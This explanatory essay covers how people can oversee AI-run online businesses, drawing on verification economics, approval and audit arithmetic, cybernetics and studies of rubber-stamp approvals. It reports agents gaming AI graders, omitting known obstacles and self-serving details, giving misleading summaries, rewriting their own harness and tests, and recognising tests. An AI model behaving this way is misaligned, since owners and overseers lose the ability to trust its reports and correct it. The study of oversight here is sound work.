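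Real markets may leave owners less freedom to choose goals. Competition forces a business to cover its costs, and the owner can do as they like with whatever is left. A business with a 5% profit margin can afford a generous refund policy that costs 2% of its revenue. If anyone can copy the business in an afternoon with the same agents, the margin may fall to 1%, which is too little to cover the policy. To keep it, the owner would need a rule that also bound competitors, as the law against price-fixing does. People would still choose the goals, but more as voters and legislators than as owners.

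An owner may also not care how the businesses are run. Someone with two hundred small AI-run businesses could tell each of them to make a profit and never look at them again. The agents would then decide everything else according to habits they had picked up in training. In Andon Labs' games, those habits differed between models and changed from one release to the next, so an owner who upgraded to a new model could change how all two hundred businesses treated their customers without noticing. On most readings of the first premise, the customers' interests count as well, but customers can't rewrite the instructions, so they depend on the law, as they would if the company had no owner.

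### Why checking may become scarce

Someone who chooses a good goal still has to check whether the agents are meeting it. Catalini and colleagues argue that this checking will become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. The cost of doing a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but verifying the result takes people's time and experience, which grow slowly if at all.

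Their simplified model ranks tasks by difficulty, *i*, from 0 to 1, and gives each task two costs:

Cost for an agent to do it = *i* / *K*

Cost for a person to check it = *w* × *t* / *S*

*K* is computing power combined with the knowledge that agents can reuse, *w* is the wage, and *S* is the checker's accumulated experience. *t* is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment. Firms use an agent when it costs less than *w*. They can afford to check the work when checking costs less than *B*, the most anyone will pay for it. These two conditions divide tasks into four kinds.

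| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper for an agent to do** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Cheaper for a person to do** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Doubling *K* halves the cost of doing each task but doesn't change the cost of checking it, so tasks move from the bottom row to the top row without moving left. If people can afford to check only 40% of tasks, the other 60% will go unchecked once agents can do everything.

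The model also predicts that checking will become more expensive as people get less practice, which is also why fewer junior posts could mean fewer supervisors later. If agents take over half of the routine work and nobody practises more in simulations to make up for it, *S* eventually falls by half and the cost of checking doubles. Catalini and his co-authors call this the "missing junior loop". It fits the fall in junior hiring in ADP's payroll data, although those data don't show that anyone has become worse at checking. Experts also face the "codifier's curse", in which each correction they make becomes training data that helps agents take over more of their work.

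Alignment appears in the model as something that people have to maintain. In the long run its level, between 0 and 1, is:

Alignment = *T* / (*T* + *η* × gap)

Here *T* is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, *η* is how quickly agents drift from what people intended, and the gap is the share of tasks that agents can do minus the share that people can check. With *T* at 0.1 and *η* at 1, alignment falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4. Raising *T* to 0.5 while the gap stays at 0.4 would raise alignment to about 0.56. Work that is both unchecked and misaligned uses up resources while looking productive. The model predicts that firms will sell such work anyway, because they keep the gains and other people bear much of the risk. It also predicts that pay and profits will move towards those who can check work, prove where it came from or insure it.

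None of these are measurements, because the economists did not estimate the parameters from data. They also left the full formal treatment of several extensions for a later version. The definition of the gap is another weakness. Suppose agents can do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, but only 40% are in both groups. The gap is zero, so the equation predicts perfect alignment, even though a third of what the agents do goes unchecked. Catalini and his co-authors recognise that the unchecked share creates the danger, but they use the gap in the equation as an approximation. It could be a poor one in an economy where people are good at checking mainly the tasks that agents can't do.

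### A funeral programme and a damp wall

A person can check a funeral programme in about two minutes by comparing the names, dates and times with the form the family filled in. At $60 an hour, the check costs $2, compared with the roughly $170 that Fable's business charged per order. If the checker misses a mistake, the family will probably find it within a day.

An online business could use agents to design wall insulation for old houses. A bad design traps moisture, and the rot appears after five years. If we put five years of working time, about 10,000 hours, into the formula with *S* at 1, checking one design costs $600,000, which nobody would pay.

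The figure is absurd because the checker doesn't spend five years working. Catalini and his co-authors multiply by the delay because the checker remains responsible until the result is known, but being responsible for a wall is much cheaper than watching it. An experienced building engineer could perhaps find most of the faults in two and a half hours, for $150. The model can represent this only if the engineer has 4,000 times as much experience at the same wage. It allows for experts who foresee problems, but their wages can also rise faster than their speed, which would make checking even more expensive.

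The delay does more harm because it can leave homeowners to pay for the damage. Suppose one design in a hundred causes $50,000 of rot, an average of $500 per design. A $150 check that catches 80% of the bad designs prevents an average of $400 of damage, so it is well worth the money. But if the business has closed by the time the rot appears, as it may have, skipping the check saves the business $150 and the homeowners pay for the repairs. This is why the model includes liability and insurance as ways to raise *B*. An insurer that expected to pay for the rot would have good reason to insist on the engineer's check.

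The delay also lets mistakes pile up. A business that sells 1,000 designs a year will have sold 5,000 before the first wall rots, and about 50 of them will be bad. A person would have the same problem but would probably have designed far fewer walls by then.

### Whether AI can do the checking

Catalini and his co-authors think that using AI to check AI's work would often make matters worse, even though agents that can design a wall can presumably check one. Their model includes the possibility that the cost of AI checking falls towards zero as computing power grows. But two models trained on similar data tend to miss the same kinds of mistake, so the second may approve exactly those that the first is likely to make. The firm's records would then show that almost everything had passed inspection, while alignment got worse.

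How much worse depends on a number they assume is large but do not measure. Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 jobs. The table shows how many of those mistakes different checkers would miss.

| Checker | Share of mistakes missed | Mistakes left in 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 |
| AI with the same blind spots | 60% | 30 |
| Careful person | 20% | 10 |
| AI with independent errors | 10% | 5 |

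Even the AI checker with shared blind spots is better than no checker. It does harm when it replaces the careful person, which triples the number of mistakes, or makes the owner overconfident. An owner who trusted it and took ten times as many orders would send out 300 mistakes instead of 30. The argument is therefore strongest against firms that replace good human checks with AI, and weakest where nobody was checking before.

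Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. An agent that learns from a checker's approval can learn what the checker overlooks, and its remaining mistakes are then the ones the checker is least likely to catch. It would help to use a different model as the checker and to compare the work with evidence that neither model controls, such as a bank statement or a permit office's decision.

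Another approach is to let agents with competing interests check each other. In the Arena, agents could report each other to the management. Sol used this to demand a penalty for a price cut that Opus 5 had made in response to Sol's own. The management never acted on any complaint, so the games don't show whether reporting would work if it had consequences. But they suggest that an agent will report what is useful to it and may leave out its own part.

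Andon Labs used both people and AI to check the agents running its real vending machines. In August 2025 its staff could still follow almost every conversation with customers. They could not read all of the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other, so the company also ran separate AI overseers. This arrangement makes sense because staff concentrate on what customers see, and the overseers might be the only ones able to see a scheme that two agents worked out between themselves.

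Catalini and his co-authors' claim that checking will stay with people is also partly a matter of definition. In their model, once a check becomes measurable by machine, such as a test that a program must pass, it counts as part of the work, not as human verification. Human verification is whatever remains, so we can't use the model to predict how much of it there will be. The funeral programme would probably need none. For the wall, an AI could greatly shorten the delay by simulating thirty winters of damp in minutes, but somebody would still need evidence from real walls that the simulation was right.

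An AI checker also has to be told what counts as a fault. If it only checked whether the bank balance had grown, it would approve a year of price-fixing and unpaid refunds. Somebody has to decide that these are faults, and an owner who never looks at the business is unlikely to do it.

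## How a person can keep an overview of an organisation run by agents

An owner who wants to check on the agents can approve single actions in advance, audit a sample of actions afterwards, follow summary measures such as revenue and complaints, or try to understand the organisation as a whole. An owner can do any one of these well and still miss something important. Suppose the agents of an online translation business have promised 400 customers free corrections for a year. An owner who approves every large refund may have no idea that they made this promise. An audit of random translations would not reveal it either, and a revenue chart would show only that sales had improved.

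Overview takes some understanding of the whole. Approvals, audits and measures are useful as far as they add to that understanding.

### What an owner should be able to answer

At any time, the owner should be able to say what the organisation owns, what it owes, what it has promised, whom it may be harming, and what it has changed about itself. The table gives examples from the translation business, with evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents report.

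| Question | Example | Evidence from outside the agents |
|---|---|---|
| What does it own? | $14,000, a web address, a list of 3,000 customers | The bank and the web-address registrar |
| What does it owe? | $900 for hosting, $2,100 in sales tax | Suppliers' bills and the tax authority |
| What has it promised? | A year of free corrections for 400 customers | Sent emails and the website's terms |
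| Whom may it be harming? | Patients who rely on a mistranslated leaflet | Complaints, payment disputes, another translator's opinion |
| What has it changed in itself? | A stricter rule for granting refunds | A log that the agents cannot edit |

Money is the easiest thing to track, because banks and suppliers keep their own records. Nobody outside the business keeps a list of its promises, which can be expensive to fulfil. With $14,000 in the bank and $3,000 in debts, the business seems to have $11,000 to spare. But if half of the 400 customers ask for a correction, and each correction costs $40 in model time and partial refunds, that will use up $8,000 of it. Harm is even harder to see, because a patient who takes the wrong dose after reading a mistranslated leaflet may never find out who translated it.

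### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose the agents make 5,000 decisions a day and escalate 2% of them to the owner for approval. If each of these 100 requests takes four minutes, approvals take 6 hours 40 minutes, or 83% of an eight-hour day. That is probably too much. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the owner could handle 84 requests a day. The studies were about supervising machines such as drones, so the threshold may be different for office work. Even if the owner could keep up, they would be managing the business rather than keeping an overview of it.

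Agents also work at night, so about two-thirds of the requests would arrive outside an eight-hour day. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. While an agent waits for an answer, it can do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also search existing records for the answer and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Searching takes time away from the agent's other work, but it may save the owner four minutes.

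How much the agents must escalate depends on more than their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed a person to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%, probably because the second was better at identifying the cases it was getting wrong. At 5,000 decisions a day, this difference would mean 480 more reviews, or 32 more hours of work, each day. Both shares are far above 2%, which is realistic only for agents that are already reliable or for decisions where mistakes do little harm.

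Most agents in use don't yet raise this problem, because people supervise them closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Audits scale better than approvals because the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the business. If one decision in 1,000 is faulty, a person must check about 3,000 random decisions to have a 95% chance of finding even one fault (0.999^2,995 is just under 5%). At four minutes each, the checks would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, during which the agents would make about 175 more faulty decisions. If the checker misses one fault in five of those checked, the number of checks rises to about 3,740. If the translation business grew tenfold, approvals would take nearly 67 hours a day, while an audit would still need about 3,000 checks.

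The owner needs far fewer checks if they know where to look. Suppose all the faults are in the 250 refund decisions that the agents make each day. One refund decision in 50 is then faulty, and about 150 checks are enough, which takes ten hours instead of 200. But if the owner guesses wrong and checks only refunds, they will miss faults in the advertising. It makes sense to use most of the checks on the riskiest kinds of decision and a few on everything else.

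Random checks will probably miss a single disastrous decision. An agent can propose a price-fixing cartel in one email, and a person who checks 100 of that day's 5,000 decisions at random has a 2% chance of seeing it. Advance approval is therefore better for rare decisions that can do great or permanent damage, while audits suit frequent decisions that are easy to correct.

### How many businesses one person can supervise

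Robotics researchers faced a similar problem when they wanted one person to operate several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that a person can run effectively the *fan-out*, and estimate it like this:

Fan-out = 1 + (unattended time / attention time)

Unattended time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Attention time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If an AI-run shop can go 55 minutes unattended and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise 1 + 55/5 = 12 shops. Someone with two hundred businesses that need five minutes each takes 1,000 minutes to attend to them all, so every business has to run safely unattended for more than two working days.

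The formula gives an upper limit, and real supervisors fall well short of it. A machine that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem, so Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the attention time. If each shop waits an average of five minutes, the fan-out drops from 12 to 6.5. In their simulation, people supervised four drones. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. The cut was still 36% in a highly automated version where the operator handled only exceptions.

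Attention time also grows with the number of machines. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood) divides it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and remembering takes longer when their situations differ. Olsen and Wood's early estimates of unattended time were also too high, because people often stepped in before a robot got stuck, either because they could see it heading for a dead end or because they didn't trust it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. It found that the wider the gap between the two, the further the real fan-out falls below the limit.

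Failure can be harder to see in a business than in a robot. A robot that has driven into a tree has visibly stopped, but a business that refuses valid refunds may be earning more than before. If profit is the measure of acceptable performance, the owner could leave such a business alone indefinitely. An agent can also score well on how long it can be left unsupervised by doing very little. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lets people neglect it for longer, and the agent that slept for more than 40 hours in Bottleneck Labs' trial needed very little supervision.

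The formula also treats the machines as independent, but two hundred businesses that run on the same model may all go wrong on the day of an update. If each needs five minutes of a person's attention, the last in the queue would wait more than two working days. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that with so many agents, supervision becomes a matter of deciding which of them deserve scrutiny.

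### Steve-001's policy engine

In Steve-001, the harness that runs Skyfall AI's three small businesses, software makes much of that choice. A component called the policy engine decides which actions reach the owner. By Skyfall AI's account, a decision goes through these steps:

1. An agent proposes an action in a structured form, such as a refund of $45 to one customer. The proposal can carry a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence.
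2. The engine checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against an ordered list of rules. The owner sets some of these rules, and Steve learns others over time.
3. The matching rule leads to one of four outcomes: run automatically, run and notify, request approval, or block.
4. The rule and any checks it requires stay attached to the decision, so that someone can later find out why the action went ahead.
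5. Steve compares the result with the forecast and uses the difference to correct its model of the business.

In Skyfall's example, the owner lets Steve pay refunds of up to $30 automatically, and the engine holds anything larger for approval. The order of the rules matters when more than one applies to the same action. Suppose the owner also wants to block refunds to anyone who has already had three that month. If the engine applies the first rule that fits, as such systems usually do, the block has to come before the $30 rule, or it will never stop a refund of $30 or less.

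A limit on single refunds also leaves gaps. An agent could pay $90 as three refunds of $30, or pay 200 customers $30 each and spend $6,000 without asking. The owner needs further limits per customer and per day.

"Run and notify" is a good compromise for actions that the owner can undo, such as a change to the home page, but it does not prevent irreversible ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a message the owner receives after the agent has acted is "notification rather than control".

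Some products are stricter. According to its documentation, Capx, which also offers AI-run company departments, requires the founder's approval for spending money, publishing, merging code into the main version and making destructive changes, however much freedom the founder has given the agents elsewhere. This is simpler than a list of limits and harder to bypass, but it involves the founder in managing any business that spends money regularly.

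Forecasts give the owner an easy way to judge the agents without understanding each decision. If Steve attaches 80% confidence to 50 forecasts, about 40 should come true. If only 25 do, the owner has good reason to lower the spending limits, even without knowing what was wrong with the advertising. However, an agent could improve this score by forecasting only easy things, and a correct forecast can leave out what matters most. For example, an email campaign may bring in the predicted sales but also annoy thousands of people.

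Skyfall's planned public dashboards would list the agents' scheduled jobs as well as their past decisions. The scheduled jobs may be the most useful part for an owner, because there is still time to stop them. But the same system produces both the work and the record of it, so the record is not an independent check. Even a complete list would not give the owner an overview, since reading 5,000 decisions at ten seconds each would take almost 14 hours.

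### When the system rewrites its own rules

Steve can also change how it works. Stanciuc describes a routine website update that its growth agent and engineering agent kept passing back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access needed to make the change. Steve eventually rewrote its own harness so that a coordinating agent decides what happens when agents disagree.

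This is a sensible repair, and few owners would want to be woken for it. But it affects every later disagreement, and some disagreements are useful. If the engineering agent sent back an update that had failed a test, the coordinator could now order the agent to go ahead with it. Under the old arrangement the update would have stalled, which is annoying but safer than a broken checkout page. Steve could also have ended the deadlock by giving the agent the access it lacked. That would have looked like an even smaller change, but the agent would have kept the access for all its other work.

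Skyfall says the policy engine governs these changes under the owner's rules, so the owner has to decide which ones need approval. The owner could reasonably base this on what each change affects.

| What changes | Example | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| A working method that is easy to restore | New wording for a customer email | Run automatically and keep the old version |
| The division of work between agents | A coordinator settles disputes | Run and notify, after a trial |
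| Access or spending power | An agent gains access to the bank account | Request approval |
| Tests, logs and measures | A shorter test before website updates | Request approval |
| The owner's rules | The refund limit rises from $30 to $300 | Block unless the owner makes the change |

Tests belong near the bottom of the table because they affect what the owner can see. Steve can update its own tests and change which ones it uses to check a result. A system that fails 10% of its tests can reach zero failures by doing better work or by dropping the tests it fails, and the dashboard will show the same number either way. Rules that Steve learns need similar care. A learned rule that requires approval for refunds above $20 only adds caution, but one that allows $50 refunds without approval would undo the owner's decision.

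Small changes can also add up. Steve tried different versions of its customer emails, kept the ones that performed best and wrote them into its instructions. If "best" means most sales, each round could make the emails slightly pushier. An owner who compared each version only with the one before might accept fifty small changes that together produce an email they would have rejected at the start. The owner would see the drift by comparing the current instructions, perhaps once a month, with the last version they read in full.

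### Overseeing something more complex than oneself

No owner can follow everything that such a business does. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained why in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book on how machines, organisms and societies keep themselves under control. His measure of complexity is *variety*, the number of states that an observer can tell apart. His *law of requisite variety* holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as a formula:

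*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses) − *K*

Each *V* is the logarithm of a number of possibilities, and *K* is the variety that the system absorbs without responding, for example with spare cash. Suppose 64 kinds of trouble can hit the translation business and the owner has eight possible responses. In logarithms to base 2, these are 6 and 3. If spare cash absorbs another 1, at least 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 remains, which means at least four different outcomes, though the owner probably wants only one.

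Ashby concluded that a controller with a fixed capacity faces an absolute limit on how much it can control, however well it is organised. It can still choose what to control. An owner could closely control safety and debts, and accept mistakes by the agents on minor matters such as the colour of the website.

The difficulty of overseeing an organisation depends on how varied its disturbances are, not on size in itself, so 5,000 nearly identical orders may be easier to oversee than 50 unusual ones. Disturbances can also be less varied than they look. Forty complaints in a day may all come from one bad email template, and correcting it deals with all of them. Ashby noted that if the same disturbance keeps coming back, a person can build a machine to handle it. Steve's policy engine works this way. The owner decides once about refunds of up to $30, and the engine applies the decision thousands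 of times. It helps much less with situations nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

The law leaves room for some simple controls. Apart from its *K* term, the formula assumes that different troubles lead to different outcomes when the owner gives them the same response. Freezing all payments breaks this assumption, because the money stays in the account whether the trouble is a fraud, a faulty agent or a mistaken order. A person can therefore prevent some of the worst outcomes in a business they barely understand. But a freeze also leaves honest suppliers unpaid, so the owner still has to know enough to judge when it is worth doing.

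Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, went further and proved that, under broad conditions, a controller that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it controls. Owners need a rough model of whatever they want to control, but they don't need to keep track of all 5,000 daily decisions, because they aren't trying to control all of them. The model should be their own, because an owner who relies entirely on Steve's model of customers and costs has no independent way to notice when it is wrong.

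The law cannot be used to calculate how many hours of attention are enough, because nobody has counted the variety of a real business, and the count would depend on which differences matter. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that a single audit cannot be the only control on a fleet of agents that keep choosing new courses of action. The paper describes this as an application of the law rather than a proof.

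Stafford Beer built a theory of management on Ashby's law. In *The Viable System Model* (1989), he argues that any organisation able to survive independently needs five functions. The table uses Espejo and Gill's plainer names for these functions, from *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*.

| Function | What it does | In the translation business |
|---|---|---|
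| Implementation | Produces the goods or services | Agents that translate and serve customers |
| Co-ordination | Keeps the working units out of each other's way | Rules for handing over work |
| Control | Shares out resources and holds units to account | A managing agent with a budget |
| Intelligence | Watches the outside world and plans ahead | An agent that studies customers and rivals |
| Policy | Settles identity and purpose | The owner |

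Steve's deadlock was a failure of co-ordination. In Beer's model, each working unit contains all five functions on a smaller scale, so it can deal with most of its own problems. It has to do so because no centre can process enough variety to direct every action in detail, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) summarises Beer's argument.

Beer also describes what goes wrong when the people responsible for policy forget this. Something breaks, and they get absorbed in a problem they understand well and never return to policy. An owner with 6 hours 40 minutes of approvals a day is in that position. They would know the refunds very well but have little time to ask whether the business should sell medical translations at all.

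The model adds two channels that bypass the ordinary reports. One is an alarm, which Beer called *algedonic*. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes it as a signal of severity that reaches the accountable person unfiltered by the hierarchy. In the translation business, a fraud warning from the bank or a complaint about a dangerous mistake could go straight to the owner's phone instead of to the agent that handles complaints.

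The other channel lets managers look at the work directly to check whether the reports they receive are accurate. Espejo and Gill advise making these checks irregular, infrequent and open. Keeping them infrequent protects the authority of human middle managers and the trust placed in them, but this reason hardly applies to agents, so the owner can look as often as time allows. Irregular timing may matter more with agents than with people, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

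Beer's evidence comes mainly from decades of consulting for companies and governments, including a large project in Chile between 1971 and 1973. He admits that nobody kept a systematic archive of the results. The model is a good checklist for finding missing functions, such as watching for changes in the law in an agent-run business. It is less useful for telling whether existing functions work well.

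### AI summaries, bank statements and spending limits

Since a person cannot read everything, an AI will have to summarise most of it. A good summary can connect events across thousands of messages, for example by linking a rise in complaints to a change of supplier. The weakness is that the agent often summarises its own work. Thirteen days after Andon Market opened, its AI manager, Luna, replied to sceptics in a post called *On Running a Real Business*. One of them had asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI ones, but Luna gave only a description and a few examples. Luna said it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without approval, and had told the people at Andon Labs when a checkout tool broke. It also wrote that revenue was growing, but gave no figure and did not mention costs. The shop made a loss that month. Even if everything in the post was true, it would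 have given a reader the wrong idea of how the business was doing.

The owner can check a summary for false statements by picking five statements and looking up the records behind them. To find omissions, the owner has to start from the records, for example by picking five customer emails at random and checking whether the summary reflects them. A second summary of the same records by another company's model may also help, though different models can miss the same things.

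A bank statement is harder for the agents to influence, because the bank produces it. It shows who paid the business, whom the business paid and how much is left. If the agents report 40 sales and the account shows 37, the owner can ask about the other three. But a statement covers only money that has moved, so it doesn't show when the agents wrongly refuse a refund. Prepaid orders can also make a troubled business look healthy. If 100 customers each pay $120 for a year of translations, the balance rises by $12,000 before the business has done the work.

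Spending limits protect even an owner who doesn't understand what the agents are doing, because they cap how much the agents can spend. Agents using a prepaid card with $1,000 on it can't spend more than $1,000. Refused payments are also informative, since an agent that hits its limit every day either needs more money for good work or is trying to do something the owner did not expect.

However, much of the harm an agent can do requires almost no spending. A spending limit would not have stopped the agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial that invoiced strangers. It also would not stop a business from selling insulation designs that make walls rot, because the business could sell any number of them without spending money. An owner worried about this needs a limit on what the agents may sell or promise, such as no more than twenty designs until an engineer has checked them.

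## Whether human oversight holds up in practice

An alarm or an approval request protects an organisation only if somebody responds well to it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this is difficult for people who supervise machines. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where machines did the routine work while people watched for trouble and took over when it came. Her argument goes roughly like this:

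1. People can't watch closely for something that rarely happens. In experiments, even highly motivated people lost their concentration after about half an hour.
2. People lose skills that they don't use. Someone who has spent years watching a machine run a plant may be a beginner again at running it.
3. The machine handles ordinary situations, so people take over only in unusual ones, which demand more skill than average.
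4. So the better the automation, the less ready people are when it fails.

Taking over also requires knowing what is currently happening. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The owner of an AI-run business who gets an alarm at three in the morning has had no such preparation.

Companies automate decisions because machines make them better or faster than people do, so a person monitoring the system can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Making people keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

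Unlike aircraft, online businesses can usually stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A translation business loses little by taking no orders overnight, and its owner can look for the fault in the morning. But this works only for problems that set off an alarm, and Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if customers stop coming back, an advertising agent can keep sales at 40 orders a day by spending more to attract each new customer, and the owner may not notice until the money runs out.

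*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that designers tend to treat people's varied ways of working as a liability, although they are also an indispensable asset. The clerk in Luna's shop who ignored an instruction that would have emptied the sales floor is an example. But he could see the problem because he worked in the shop, and an owner who only reads reports usually can't.

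### Why agents may be harder to supervise

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. A "human in the loop" is a person who checks or approves what a system does while it is working. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this work wears down the abilities it depends on.

Supervising AI agents brings some difficulties that plant operators didn't have. The person supervising an agent is often also its user, who wants the job finished and so has a reason to click "approve". Agents produce long plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

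People also show *automation bias*, a tendency to accept what a machine suggests even when it is wrong. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which people using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without an aid missed only 3%. Even so, if people respond to everything an aid flags, one that overlooks fewer than about 7% of problems leaves fewer misses overall than having no aid (7% of 41% is just under 3%). The bias matters most when an aid is good enough to trust but still fails quite often.

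The evidence that using AI erodes skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of declining critical thinking and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Less connectivity during an easier task doesn't show that anyone has lost an ability. Bainbridge's point that skills fade without practice is more convincing, and it applies to any owner who used to do the work themselves.

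Mitchell and her co-authors also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not shown that it is happening. Developers often train models on what users approve. A tired supervisor approves whatever is easy to read, so the next model may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that attract few questions.

Critics could reply that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors doubt this because a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent acts. Data on coding agents partly support both sides.

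### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval for all actions. New users did so in about 20% of sessions. The share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

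Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a *turn* lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving every step as they gain experience, and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Data from its own staff fit this view. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

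That interpretation is reasonable, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many faults people miss. If 10% of turns contain a fault, a user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching nearly all the faults or none of them. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so the change in settings itself accounts for part of the increase. And people who still use Claude Code after 750 sessions may have been more attentive from the start.

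Agents can also stop and ask for help. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses independent data on real coding sessions, found that Claude Code asked for clarification much less often, in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. Owners therefore have reason to be cautious about relying on agents to ask when they are unsure. In an autonomous online organisation, usually nobody is watching who could interrupt instead.

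### A test with dangerous commands

Planting faults is the best way to find out whether people catch them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Anthropic then tested auto mode, an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, on the same commands.

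The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to the automated check would therefore have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%.

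The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the fading attention Bainbridge described, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their normal work, or known too little about the system to judge the command.

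Anthropic was assessing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they probably took less care than they would have at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The gap was very large, though, so these problems may not account for all of it.

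Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects, 11,429 reviews in all. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

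The reviewers may have been right to relax, because the agents could have been getting better. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, but they found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which suggests that better code wasn't the whole explanation. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. The data make it likely that reviewers became less careful, but with a final approval rate of 42%, they were still far from approving everything.

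### Reports that leave things out

People who stop checking individual actions rely more on what the agents report. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety document, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had noticed them.

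Suppose a translation agent can't open page 12 of a medical leaflet. It translates the other pages, sends them to the customer and reports that it has delivered the leaflet. The report contains no false statement for the owner to catch, and the owner has no reason to ask about page 12.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but a business that runs the same model in another harness would have to add and test its own instructions.

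Two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it described its work to users. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done. The models OpenAI released in November may well be more honest than the cancelled one, since OpenAI compared them with the older GPT-6 Astra. But models evidently don't automatically report their work more accurately as they become more capable.

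Mitchell and colleagues suggest that owners test for omissions directly by giving an agent a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, and checking whether it reports the problem. This test will become less informative if models recognise it, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

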